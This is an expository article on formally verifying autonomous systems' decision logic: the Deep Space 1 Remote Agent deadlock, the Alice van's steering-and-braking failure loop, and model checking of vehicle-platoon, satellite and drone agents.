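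The same Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the executive's code to the Ames group that had done the 1997 study and challenged the group to find the error. The group wanted to know whether its tools could have found the error before the flight, so it set up a "clean room" experiment in which it had no contact with the people who had already solved the problem. It did know that the failure involved a "handshaking" exchange between a planner process and an executive process.

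Half of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they passed these lines to the other half without saying where they thought the error was. The second half worked out what the code did and wrote a small model of it. By Sunday morning they had used the model checker to find a deadlock, which was the same one that had happened in flight.

Members of both halves of the team had recognized the error by eye because it looked like the one from 1997, and the model checker confirmed that the suspicious pattern could cause a deadlock. Knowing where to look also cut the time needed to reduce the code to a model from 12 person-weeks in the first study to about two hours. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model checker can quickly settle a specific question about a few hundred lines of code, but weaker evidence that a team with no failure to explain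 would have found the deadlock in the executive's full code.

The second study used a new tool, Java PathFinder, which the group had developed because modelling had been slow in 1997. This first version automatically translated Java programs into SPIN's language. The executive was written in Lisp, so the researchers still had to rewrite the suspicious code in Java by hand.

### How much the search covered

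Pecheur sums up the weekend by saying that verification had found the bug "two years ago", but it had found only the same pattern of error in other code. Repairing the error there did not stop it from appearing in the code that failed in flight, which the programmers wrote after the first study had ended. The researchers had also set out to evaluate the method, not to validate the Remote Agent, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to model the whole executive.

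In the part that the researchers modeled, the search found orders of events that the programmers had not anticipated, and every error in the model was also in the Lisp code. During the flight, such an error disabled the spacecraft's decision layer, even though the mission's managers had good reason to consider this improbable.

Finding five errors doesn't show how many others the model left out. Havelund and colleagues decided informally which details to drop and did not prove that the model preserved every error. In the weekend model, for example, the event counter ran 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0 to keep the number of states small. If exactly three events occurred between two checks, the counter would return to its old value and the model would behave as if no events had occurred. This shortcut did no harm here, because the deadlock needs only one event at the wrong moment, but in another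 program it could produce false alarms or hide a real error.

The group later built a tool that makes such simplifications automatically and uses a logic solver to justify them. The tool replaces two counters that can grow forever with the answers to questions such as "are the two counters equal?" If they are equal and one goes up, the answer becomes "no". If they differ and one goes up, the tool may not be able to determine whether they now match, so the checker tries both answers. The simplified program can therefore do everything the original can, and possibly more. A person still has to choose the questions, and a poor choice makes the result too vague to prove anything.

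Even a perfect model of the executive would have left out the planner, which had 233 of the 580 problem reports, compared with 100 for the executive. An executive that never deadlocks will still carry out a bad plan. Ideally, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, 2000) would have proved that the planner's model could produce only plans that met the requirements, but they expected this to be undecidable in general. Instead, they ran 289 tests and used a program to check each plan against a list of requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English. These checks could show that a plan was acceptable, but not that it was good or that the list was complete.

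The planner could also fail by not finding a plan in time. The tests covered every pair of chosen input values, but one such failure depended on three values together: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next photographs and the length of a turn. The developers found it by luck. About two months before the flight, new mission restrictions forced the team to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one, which left less slack between activities and made planning harder. The team worked out 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. It estimated from the results that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or roughly 860 of the 172,800 seconds in two days, and prepared a procedure for that case.

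The planner produced no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of its reliability. They knew of no way to measure how much of a planner's model a set of tests covers, and Leahy and colleagues still described this gap in 2024. Researchers at Ames tried model checkers on a small sample of a planner's model, with all timing removed. Pecheur warns that checking the engine and the model separately is not enough, because a correct engine with a correct model can still fail to recognize a fault.

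Bernard and colleagues concluded that their tests had focused too much on the models and too little on the engines. They recommended formal methods for the engines, especially the executive's, because later missions would reuse the engines and could share the cost of verifying them. The models would change with every mission, so they would need cheaper checks that spacecraft engineers could run themselves.

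### Checking a rover's decisions from written requirements

A more recent NASA toolchain reduces the hand translation that took up most of the 1997 study. *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems*, by Hejase, Katis and Mavridou, applies it to Troupe, a project in which four to ten rovers map an area together. Each rover's decision layer is a state machine with smaller state machines inside it. The state "characterize zone", for example, contains the states "drive", "acquire data" and "transmit".

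Engineers draw the state machine in Simulink, a graphical modelling program. They write each requirement in restricted English using a tool called FRET, which translates it into temporal logic. A second tool, CoCoSim, attaches the requirements to the Simulink model, translates both and runs a model checker, so the engineers don't need to write a separate model for the checker.

Hejase and colleagues wrote 196 requirements from four templates. The requirements covered which internal state the rover enters first, when it moves between states, when an event counts as having happened, and which settings, such as speed, the rover sends to its controllers. The analysis took 48 minutes and 23 seconds. All 95 requirements about moving between states failed at first, and the other 101 passed.

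One of the failed requirements was that a rover that has finished acquiring data in one segment of its zone must then transmit the data. In the counterexample, the rover went straight to its next phase, relaying data for other rovers. The requirement failed because it used the value of the "segment finished" event from the previous step, while the model used the current one, and because the "zone finished" event was true at the same moment and had priority in the model. The researchers decided that the model was right and the requirements were wrong. They rewrote all 95 requirements to use current values and to apply only when no higher-priority event was true, and every requirement then passed.

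This result was useful because it exposed a rule about priorities that the written requirements had left out. But it depended on the engineers' judgement. A rover that maps the last segment of its zone might well finish the segment and the zone together, and would then skip the "transmit" state. The other rovers might still receive the data from that segment, depending on what happened in the relay phase. The revised requirement no longer covers this case.

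The 196 requirements also came from the same breakdown of the mission as the state machine. Meeting them is good evidence that the Simulink model follows the design, but much weaker evidence that the design will succeed in mapping the area. All four templates concern what must be true now or at the next step, and none has the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows", the form that exposed the missed event in 1997. Two rovers could each satisfy every requirement about their own states and still wait for each other for ever.

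Requirements can come from outside the design. In one of the case studies in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), researchers derived the requirements for an inspection rover from a hazard analysis, then checked them with CoCoSim and with Event-B, a method for building and proving formal models. In another, they had to verify an existing grasping system. Its developers had not formalized detailed requirements, so the researchers first had to work out what the requirements were. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) proposes to develop a catalogue of common patterns, which might make this step easier.

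The tools also still need much manual work. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the combination of FRET and CoCoSim the most advanced toolchain in aerospace for turning written requirements into formal models. But its users have to match the variables in the requirements to those in the Simulink model, build some models by hand for complex requirements, and know how to use several specialized tools.

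## Alice: a driverless van whose layers worked against each other

The two tasks that stopped the Remote Agent both belonged to its executive, so a thorough check of that component alone could have found the error. Alice, a driverless van that a team led by the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered in a 2007 competition, failed because of how the parts of its software interacted. Each part did roughly what its designers intended, but together they left the van lurching in the middle of an intersection.

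The competition was the Urban Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which vehicles drove themselves through streets with live traffic. About 50 students and researchers worked on Alice for 15 months. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, count 48 programs in Alice's software and more than 100 threads, which are tasks running at the same time, but Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, gives about 25 programs and 200 threads.

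### A chain of modules

Five modules drove the van, each taking instructions from the one before:

- The mission planner chose which roads to take between checkpoints.
- The traffic planner applied the traffic rules and decided whether to stay in lane, overtake, reverse or wait.
- The path planner turned that decision into a path made of waypoints.
- The path follower computed the steering and acceleration needed to stay on the path.
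- A program called Gcdrive sent the commands to the steering, brakes, throttle and gearbox, and protected them from damage.

The mission planner and traffic planner belong to the decision layer, the path follower and Gcdrive belong to the control layer, and the path planner is on the border between the two.

The team divided the work this way because its vehicle in a 2005 race had relied on one central program to deal with faults, and that program could not respond properly to certain combinations of them. Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, blame this for most of the 2005 failure and say the program had been too complex to verify. In Alice, each module handled the faults it could and reported the rest to the module above. Wongpiromsarn and Murray expected this isolation to let the team test and verify each module "much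 more fully".

The team tested each component separately, which required assumptions about how the other components and the road would behave. Mitra and colleagues describe those assumptions as "reasonable-sounding but informal".

### Stuck in a left turn

One part of the qualifying event, Test Area A, required vehicles to stop at a junction, merge into a stream of 10 to 12 human-driven cars, and then keep circling a loop for 30 minutes. Two of Alice's safety features mattered there. Gcdrive limited how quickly the steering could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. The path follower's obstacle-avoidance function braked hard if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path.

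The failure went round in a loop:

1. The van is moving slowly, and the path planner asks for a sharp left turn.
2. The steering protection keeps the wheels from turning fast enough.
3. The van leaves its path.
4. Obstacle avoidance detects the deviation and brakes.
5. The path planner computes a new path from the van's current position. To complete the merge, this path has an even sharper turn, and the loop starts again at step 2.

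Braking made the next turn harder here, although it usually makes a situation safer. The fault reports also helped keep the loop going. Whenever obstacle avoidance stepped in, the path follower reported a failure, and the path planner responded with a new path. Because the path planner kept finding one, it presumably had no failure of its own to report to the traffic planner.

This loop had never appeared in more than 300 miles of autonomous test driving or in extensive simulation. According to Wongpiromsarn, Alice behaved unsafely in both of its runs at Test Area A. Unlike the rare deadlock on Deep Space 1, Alice's failure may have been quite likely once the van was turning sharply at low speed in traffic. Two runs are too few to estimate how likely, but they suggest that testing had rarely included the dangerous conditions, and that a tester who suspected the interaction might have reproduced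 it in an afternoon.

### Staying inside a boundary between updates

After the competition, members of the team looked for a proof that would rule out this kind of failure. Real vehicles seldom fit the decidable classes of hybrid automata, so *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, defines a class based on how engineers commonly build controllers.

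In a *periodically controlled hybrid automaton*, the controller reads the system's state at roughly regular intervals, chooses an output and holds it until the next update. The physical state changes continuously in between. Messages such as a new path may also arrive between updates, but they don't affect the output until the next one.

The proof depends on an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once it starts inside. If no state in the set is dangerous, the system is safe. One of the paper's examples is a controller that tries to hold a quantity s near 1. It reads s every 0.1 seconds. If s is above 1, it makes s fall at a rate of 1 per second, and otherwise it makes s rise at the same rate. Suppose s starts between 0.9 and 1.1. To show that it can never go above 1.1, one has to consider two cases:

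- If the last reading was 1 or less, s is rising, but it is at least 0.1 below the limit. It needs at least 0.1 seconds to get there, and by then the controller has taken another reading.
- If the last reading was above 1, s is falling, so it is moving away from the limit.

The same argument works for the lower limit, so the range from 0.9 to 1.1 is an invariant set. With a reading only every 0.2 seconds, s could reach 1.2.

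Wongpiromsarn and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. At each boundary of the set, either the state was far enough away at the last update that it can't reach the boundary before the next update, or the controller's output pushes the state back inwards. Checking a set this way doesn't require solving the equations of motion, but someone still has to propose a set that works.

### An invariant set for the van

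The model of Alice has seven continuous variables: the van's two position coordinates, its heading, its speed v, its distance from the next waypoint, its deviation e from the path, and its heading error h, which is the angle between the van and the path. At each update, the controller asks for the steering angle

−k₁e − k₂h,

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. A van to the left of its path, or pointing to the left of it, therefore steers right. The model represents the steering protection by capping the angle at δv, where δ is another constant, so a slower van can't steer as far. The real van limited how quickly the steering turned, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call the cap a simplifying but conservative substitute.

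The cap shows why braking was harmful. A van with wheelbase L and steering angle φ drives in a circle of radius L/tan φ. With L = 3.5 metres and δ = 0.1, one of the combinations for which the paper plots results, the tightest possible turn depends on speed as follows:

| Speed | Largest steering angle | Radius of the tightest turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.4 radians (23°) | 8 metres |
| 2 m/s | 0.2 radians (11°) | 17 metres |
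| 1 m/s | 0.1 radians (6°) | 35 metres |

If the van brakes from 4 to 1 m/s in this model, a turn that it could have made becomes impossible.

The invariant set has to limit more than the deviation. A van at the edge of the permitted strip and pointing outwards would leave the strip at once. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues therefore combined three conditions:

- The deviation is at most ε to either side.
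- The steering angle that the controller asks for is at most φ in either direction.
- The speed stays below a maximum and above a minimum of φ_b/δ, where φ_b is at least as large as φ.

The second condition limits the heading. At the left edge, where e = ε, it requires k₁ε + k₂h ≤ φ, so h can be at most (φ − k₁ε)/k₂. If the designers choose φ no larger than k₁ε, h can't be positive, so the van points along the path or back towards it. The deviation changes at the rate v sin h, so it can't grow. The minimum speed ensures that the cap never prevents the van from steering to the angle the controller commands.

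### Conditions on brakes and paths

In this model, the path planner and the source of the brake commands are outside the system that the proof covers. Either can send the controller a message at any moment, and the model has to define what happens next. Mitra and colleagues recommend this practice, *open modelling*, in which designers state exactly what a component's surroundings may do and then analyse the component against all of it. If the surroundings can do too much, the proof fails, and the researchers have to find restrictions under which it succeeds. Those restrictions make explicit the design's assumptions about how its components interact.

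The restriction on braking follows from the minimum speed. Suppose φ_b is 0.3 radians and δ is 0.1, so the van must stay above 3 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s² and the controller updates every 0.1 seconds, the van can lose another 0.5 m/s before the controller responds to the end of a brake command. Braking may therefore begin only above 3.5 m/s. If braking begins at 5.5 m/s, it must end within (5.5 − 3.5)/5 = 0.4 seconds.

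The path must also meet several conditions:

- Each straight segment has a minimum length.
- A sharper corner needs a longer segment before it, because the van reduces its deviation and heading error as it drives along. In the paper's plotted examples, segments of up to 20 metres allow corners of no more than about 14 degrees.
- A new path starts at the van's current position and points roughly in the direction in which the van is already heading. The van must not be going too fast when it receives the path.

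The conditions on paths and brakes depend on each other. If the designers allow larger steering angles, the planner can generate paths with sharper turns, but the minimum speed rises and the brakes must release sooner. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that the team had not quantified this trade-off and had "inadvertently" allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. In simulation, a van whose path met the conditions completed a sharp left turn in a 9.6-second run. With a path that violated them, the van stuttered and kept receiving new paths during a 25.7-second run.

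The paper concludes that the design was not inherently flawed and that an unfortunate choice of parameters caused the failure. This seems too generous, because although different parameters would have prevented this failure, nothing in the design required the planner's parameters to be compatible with the steering limit. Wongpiromsarn's thesis says that the planner needs to account for the controller's constraints.

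The proof also covers only part of the task at Test Area A. It does not apply below the minimum speed, so it does not cover emergency stops triggered by obstacle avoidance or pulling away from the junction after the complete stop required before merging. It guarantees that the van stays clear of obstacles only if the planner leaves a margin at least as wide as the permitted deviation. The sets plotted in the paper allow deviations of several metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

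### Splitting requirements between modules

In a separate paper, *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System*, team members Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2008) explain that state explosion made it infeasible to model check the whole van. They used its chain of modules to break requirements for the whole system into requirements for its components, which a model checker could check separately.

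Their example concerned the gearbox. The path follower requests gear changes but doesn't control the gearbox directly, so its record of the current gear could be wrong. The system requirement was

□ (*gear_known* ∨ *full_brake*),

which means that the path follower always either has the right gear on record or commands full braking. The requirements for the components included the following:

- The gearbox module answers every request, and reports "completed" only if the gear has changed.
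- Gcdrive's central module passes on every request and every answer.
- The network eventually delivers every message.
- The path follower sends one request at a time. It commands full braking while it waits for an answer and after any report of failure.

Suppose the path follower asks for reverse. It brakes until an answer arrives, so the formula holds. If the answer is "completed", the gear has changed and the path follower updates its record. If the answer is "failed", it keeps braking. Wongpiromsarn's thesis proves by hand that the component requirements together imply the system requirement, however long the messages take. A van that braked forever would also satisfy the formula, so under a second requirement the record must be right again and again unless the hardware fails.

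The thesis uses the SPIN model checker to check a different part of Gcdrive, the logic that handled DARPA's remote emergency-stop commands. These commands could pause the van, let it run again or disable it permanently. One requirement was that a "pause" command always eventually pauses a van that has not been disabled. The check showed that this depended on Gcdrive running at least once after every command, an assumption nobody had noticed. An early version looked only at the latest command at the start of each cycle. If "pause" arrived mid-cycle and "run" followed immediately, Gcdrive would never process the "pause", and the van would not stop. The team changed the program to queue the commands and process them one by one.

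Both studies covered only the two lowest modules, the path follower and Gcdrive. Their requirements concerned messages and modes, and none related the sharpness of a path to the van's speed. For each instruction a module accepted, the designers had to specify, explicitly or implicitly, what must be true before the module could begin, and the module could reject an instruction it was unable to carry out. These preconditions could have included a requirement that the van be able to steer the path at its present speed.

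### Whether the proof could have come first

Mitra and colleagues conclude that verifying individual components is not enough to guarantee safety. Separate checks could have confirmed that Alice's path planner produced collision-free paths and that its path follower kept to any path the steering could manage. Neither check would have shown that the planner produced only paths the steering could manage. The later proof also covers only one part of the system, the controller and the vehicle, but it is useful because it states what that part needs from the planner and the brakes. The lesson therefore applies mainly to checks that leave such assumptions unstated.

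This analysis could arguably have exposed the problem before the competition. New paths and brake commands were ordinary inputs to the controller, so a modeller could have included them without having seen the failure. Proving that the van stayed near its path would then have required a minimum speed, which the modeller could have compared with the speeds at which obstacle avoidance might brake. Alice's original parameters violated the conditions of the proof.

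But the researchers already knew which few of the van's many programs to model. The steering protection was in Gcdrive, outside the path follower, and someone modelling the path follower before the race could easily have left it out as a hardware detail. Without that protection in the model, the proof would not have needed a minimum speed to keep the van near its path, so it would have succeeded and missed the fault. The proof's conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a violation shows only that the proof doesn't apply. A team preparing for a race might have dismissed a violation as a sign that the proof was too cautious.

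The emergency-stop study is better evidence that modelling can reveal a hidden assumption in advance, since Wongpiromsarn mentions no accident that prompted the study. But it dealt with a small state machine and commands whose intended effects were clear. For the left turn, the modeller would have had to connect a steering limit in one module with a braking rule in another and the shape of the paths from a third.

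If the team had found the conditions, it would still have had to make the planner meet them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues did not model the planner or prove that a corrected version would do so. A corrected planner might sometimes find no acceptable path through a gap in traffic, and the van would then have to wait or take another route. The traffic planner made that decision, using logic that had 11 states and 25 transitions for ordinary roads alone. The team had designed this logic by hand and checked it only through simulations and tests.

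## Vehicle platoons: checking an agent program's choices

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues model checked a program that decides when a car may pull into a line of moving vehicles, a decision much like Alice's merge into traffic. They could do this because they had written the program as a rational agent, with beliefs and goals that a model checker can inspect.

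A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together on a motorway. A professional driver controls the lead vehicle, and the others follow automatically at gaps of about 5 metres. A car that wants to join in front of some vehicle X goes through these steps:

1. The car sends a request to the leader.
2. If the platoon is not yet at its maximum length, the leader tells X to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres.
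3. X reports that the gap is open, and the leader sends the car an agreement.
4. The car's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The car switches on automatic speed control and closes up on the vehicle ahead.
6. When it is less than 20 metres behind that vehicle, the car switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close the gap and confirms that the car has joined.

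The order matters. A car that went straight from step 1 to step 4 would move into a 5-metre gap.

### One rule and one reasoning cycle

Each car's agent is a *belief-desire-intention* program written in the Gwendolen language. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the leader has agreed". A desire, or goal, is a state the program is meant to bring about, such as being in the platoon. The programmer supplies plans, which are rules for pursuing a goal when certain beliefs hold. An intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing, together with the remaining steps.

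With the vehicles' names left out, the rule for changing lane is:

```
+!joining : { B join_agreement, ~B changed_lane, ~G set_spacing }
     <-  +!speed_control(0), +!steering_control(0),
         perf(changing_lane), *changed_lane
```

The rule applies when the program has the goal of joining and the conditions in braces hold: it believes that it has an agreement, it doesn't believe that it has changed lane, and it has no goal of adjusting its spacing. In the steps after the arrow, the program turns off automatic speed control and steering, starts the lane change, and waits until it believes that the car is in the new lane.

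The program repeats a cycle in which it takes in new information, selects an intention, finds a plan that fits and carries out steps from it. Suppose the leader's agreement has just arrived:

1. The program adds *join_agreement* to its beliefs.
2. It returns to its intention to join, which it had suspended after sending the request.
3. It looks for a plan. The rule for sending a request no longer fits, because that rule requires the program to have no agreement. The lane-change rule now fits.
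4. It carries out the steps of the lane-change rule and suspends the intention again at the last one.
5. When *changed_lane* arrives, it looks for another plan and finds the one that turns on automatic speed control.

The program keeps trying plans until it believes that it has completed every step of joining the platoon. A separate component, the abstraction agent, turns a reading such as "18.3 metres to the vehicle ahead" into the belief "close enough".

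### Running the program against every input

AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, extends Java PathFinder, which had originally translated Java programs for SPIN but by then ran them directly on a special virtual machine. The virtual machine can save a program's state, try one continuation, then go back and try another. Because Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, AJPF can run the code that controls the car, so nobody has to model that code by hand.

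The researchers have to replace everything outside the agent with a small Java program, which supplies a new random selection of beliefs and messages each time the agent acts. AJPF follows every possible result of each random choice. With three yes-or-no inputs, there are eight branches after each action, including some in which "close enough" arrives before the agreement.

On each branch, AJPF looks up the program's beliefs, goals and latest action and compares them with the requirement. Dennis and colleagues give a simple example from their cruise-control agent:

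□ (A *accelerate* → B *safe*).

Here A means that the agent's latest action was the one named, and B again means "the agent believes". The formula is true if, whenever the agent has just chosen to accelerate, its beliefs include *safe*, meaning that it is safe to do so.

For the platoon, Kamali and colleagues wanted to show that a car starts to change lane only after it has received an agreement. They checked the case in which the agreement never comes:

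□ (G *in_platoon* ∧ ¬B *join_agreement*) → □ ¬D *change_lane*,

where G means "has the goal" and D means "does". This formula seems to permit a car that changes lane early and receives its agreement later. But AJPF would also explore a continuation in which the agreement never arrives, and a car that had already started to change lane would violate the formula there, provided that it still had the goal of joining.

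The check took about 12 hours. Kamali and colleagues also proved that the agent turns on automatic speed control only if it believes the car has changed lane, and automatic steering only if it believes the car is close enough to the vehicle ahead. Another property was that the agent eventually starts the lane change if a request always leads to an agreement.

In the satellite study described below, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time, so new information arrived only when the agent acted. This limits what "every input" means, because such a check could miss an error that depends on a belief changing between two steps of reasoning. The event that the Deep Space 1 daemon missed arrived in this kind of gap.

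### Safe choices and safe outcomes

A proof about the agent's choices doesn't guarantee what happens on the road. Under the platoon's protocol, if a joining car doesn't report success within a limited time, the leader tells X to close the gap. Suppose the agent receives the leader's agreement and starts the lane change, but the driver hesitates and moves over just after the gap has closed. The agent chose correctly, and its belief that the leader had agreed was true, but the car still pulls into a 5-metre gap.

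A second example is a simulated rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it has seen the person, it will eventually believe it has been in every square. This does not establish that the robot moves. The program listing shows that the robot adds the belief that it is in the next square immediately before it sends the command to move there, so a robot with jammed wheels would satisfy the property without leaving its first square.

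To conclude that the robot will find the person, the researchers added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays still.

An automatic theorem prover then derived the conclusion from these assumptions and the model-checking result. The jammed wheels violate the assumption about the robot's position, and a person who walks from an unsearched square to a searched one violates the assumption that people stay still. The method's advantage is that the theorem includes these assumptions, so an engineer who knows the wheels can object to them.

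For a car, another proof can supply part of the missing physics. Other researchers had already used a theorem prover to show that a following car avoids a collision if it obeys a rule about distance. Ignoring reaction time, the follower may accelerate only if

x_f + v_f²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B.

The follower is at position x_f with speed v_f, and the leader is at x_l with speed v_l. The follower can count on a deceleration of at least b, while the leader may brake as hard as B. Each side of the inequality is therefore the position where one of the cars would stop. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, b is 5 m/s² and B is 9 m/s², the follower needs 90 metres to stop and the leader may need only 50, so the gap must exceed 40 metres.

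Dennis and colleagues used *safe* to mean that the full version of this inequality holds. They checked that the agent accelerates only when it believes *safe*. This connects the program to the proof about collisions, as long as another component calculates *safe* correctly. The connection is incomplete, though, because the rule also requires a moving follower to brake when the inequality fails. An agent that held its speed instead would break the rule but still pass the check.

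### Adding time and other vehicles

AJPF cannot express time limits, and it is too slow to check several cars' programs together. Kamali and colleagues therefore used a second model checker, Uppaal, which works on timed automata and can measure durations. They hand-built a model of a leader and three followers, reducing each agent to the messages and commands it sends and receives. In the model, a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, and adjusting a gap or closing up on the vehicle ahead takes 5 to 15 seconds.

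| | AJPF | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|
| What it checked | One car's actual program | A hand-built model of a leader and three followers |
| What it left out | Durations and the other cars' programs | Beliefs, goals and plans |
| A property it proved | Without an agreement, the car never starts to change lane | When a car has an agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has already dropped back |
| Running time | About 12 hours | Under 3 seconds |

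Together, the two properties imply that a car never starts changing lanes before the gap has opened. They still don't rule out the hesitant driver, because the gap was open when the agent started the manoeuvre.

Kamali and colleagues proved that results from the two tools can be combined in this way. The proof requires that no property mix beliefs with time limits, as "within five seconds, the agent believes it has joined" does. It also requires each simplified part to allow everything the original can do. For example, a message that arrives within three seconds in the original system need only arrive eventually in the version AJPF checks, so anything AJPF proves about messages with no deadline also holds for those that arrive within three seconds.

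The hand-built model of the agents is the weakest part of the verification. To compare it with the code, the researchers described the model's behaviour in temporal formulas and used AJPF to check that the program satisfies them. This is good evidence for the behaviour the formulas describe, but Dennis notes that the model, a simple automaton, omits many of the program's responses to unexpected events, such as an agreement that the car never requested. The model also lets the leader handle only one request at a time, so it cannot show what would happen if two cars asked for neighbouring gaps at once.

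Uppaal also confirmed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The paper's durations for the separate steps add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the model presumably contains delays that the paper doesn't list. The result applies to real joining times only if those delays and durations are realistic.

A more serious omission is that the verified agent lacks two procedures for handling communication failures. One was meant to keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay in messages, and the other to dissolve the platoon if the delay persisted. When the designers added them, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property, so they left both out. The 12-hour result therefore does not cover two of the responses a real platoon would need most.

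### The cost of checking the real program

The satellite study shows more clearly how quickly the search grows. Dennis and colleagues studied an agent that moves a satellite to its place in a formation and switches to a spare fuel line if a thruster breaks. Its developers had not written it with verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused faults, and on hardware in a laboratory.

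Model checking still exposed cases that the agent could not handle. In one, a thruster broke again after the agent had repaired it. In another, the agent learned that a thruster was broken only after it had abandoned the manoeuvre. The researchers added plans for both. A tester can easily overlook such combinations of events, and finding them is good evidence that model checking catches real errors in code that people believed was working.

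A 2013 preprint of the study reports these running times on a laptop:

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster may break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader directing four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| A leader changing the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

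The rows aren't a controlled comparison, because the properties differ. With one unreliable thruster, the researchers proved that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, assuming that planning, manoeuvres and repairs succeed. With three unreliable thrusters, they proved only that it eventually believes either that it is in position or that a thruster is broken, because the stronger property would have needed an automaton too large to build in reasonable time. To save effort, they also left thruster failures out of the checks on several satellites.

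In the slowest of these runs, AJPF covered about 3.5 states a second, whereas SPIN had searched some much larger state spaces within seconds on Deep Space 1. The states are not directly comparable, since SPIN explored a short model while AJPF ran an agent program inside an interpreter inside a model checker. Most of the difference in speed comes from checking the code itself rather than a model of it.

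In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet show how much the choice of tool can matter when a translation is available. At KU Leuven in Belgium, they tried five model checkers on the decision logic of a drone that inspects pylons. The logic is a table rather than a belief-desire-intention program. Its 16 variables, such as battery level and the state of the radio link, have 221,184 possible combinations of values, and the table lists which of 17 actions to carry out for each combination. They compressed the table into short formulas, such as "land if flying and either the destination is reached or the battery is low", and translated these for each tool.

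They gave every tool 20 minutes per property. The properties included never flying without permission and always landing in an approved zone.

| Tool | Result on the full table |
|---|---|
| NuSMV | Verified all four properties, each in under 0.6 seconds |
| Alloy | Verified all four for runs of up to 50 steps, in 1 to 4 seconds each |
| SPIN | Found a violation of one property when assumptions were missing, but verified none |
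| ProB and TLC | Reached no result on any property |

SPIN, ProB and TLC handle states one at a time. If any combination of values can follow any other, the drone has about 49 billion possible steps, and a tool that examined a million a second would need more than 13 hours to check them all. NuSMV represents whole sets of states with compact diagrams. Alloy turns the search for a bad run into one large logic problem and passes it to a solver. Because Alloy's search is limited to 50 steps, it could miss a violation that takes longer to develop.

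The comparison didn't include AJPF, and Dinh and Holvoet warn against generalizing from one case or treating their models as the best possible ones. A table with no memory is also unusually easy to translate, whereas an agent program has suspended intentions and changing goals that a translator might get wrong. Still, the result suggests that AJPF's running times are a poor guide to how hard the decisions themselves are to check. Dennis and colleagues have tried using AJPF to generate a model from the agent's code and passing it to a faster checker, which could keep the link to the real program with less computation.

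### Assumptions added to complete a proof

None of the drone's four properties holds in every situation. For instance, the drone can't warn its operator of a low battery when the radio link is down. Dinh and Holvoet started each check with no assumptions, studied the counterexample, added an assumption that excluded it and checked again until the property held. The resulting list includes "the communication link never gets lost" and "once the start permission has been given, it should never be taken back".

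This procedure explicitly lists the conditions under which the drone's decisions are correct. The risk is that an assumption goes on the list whenever the proof requires it, whether or not anyone has evidence that it is true. A radio link can fail, for example, and the proof then guarantees nothing about warnings. The cruise-control experiment described earlier showed the same risk on a smaller scale, when an assumption about careful drivers hid a fault in the agent.

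It isn't always clear which inputs are unrealistic. Dennis and colleagues let their cruise-control agent receive reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at once. They point out that a faulty sensor might report this, although excluding the combination as impossible would save time.

The researchers also have to identify the possible inputs. For the satellites, they read the abstraction component's code and listed every belief it could add. They found the possible messages by reading the other agents' code, so their results don't cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown sender. They did this by hand and wanted to automate it to avoid overlooking inputs.

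Even with a complete list, the verification assumes that the beliefs are accurate. AJPF won't detect an error if the platoon's abstraction agent reports "close enough" at 30 metres instead of 20. Dinh and Holvoet likewise assume that the drone always reads its 16 variables correctly. They suggest adding "unknown" as a possible value, so that the logic has to cover cases where the drone can't tell whether it is flying. This helps when the sensors can detect that a reading is uncertain, but not when they report a wrong value as certain.

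### How small an agent can be

In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher, who co-authored the platoon and satellite studies, whether rational agents would stay transparent as they grew. Fisher replied that even large sets of rules remain fairly readable, but that "the proof/analysis mechanisms do not scale so well". He said they intended to keep the agent "as small as possible" and that verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible. He hoped that a good logical language could express in 1,000 rules, or even 100, what might otherwise take a network of 100,000 nodes.

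Making the agent smaller is a sensible response to the running times, but it can move difficult decisions to other parts of the system. Fisher told Muehlhauser that planning belonged in separate modules, which would offer plans for the agent to choose between. Even a correct agent would then depend on the quality of those plans, as the executive on Deep Space 1 did.

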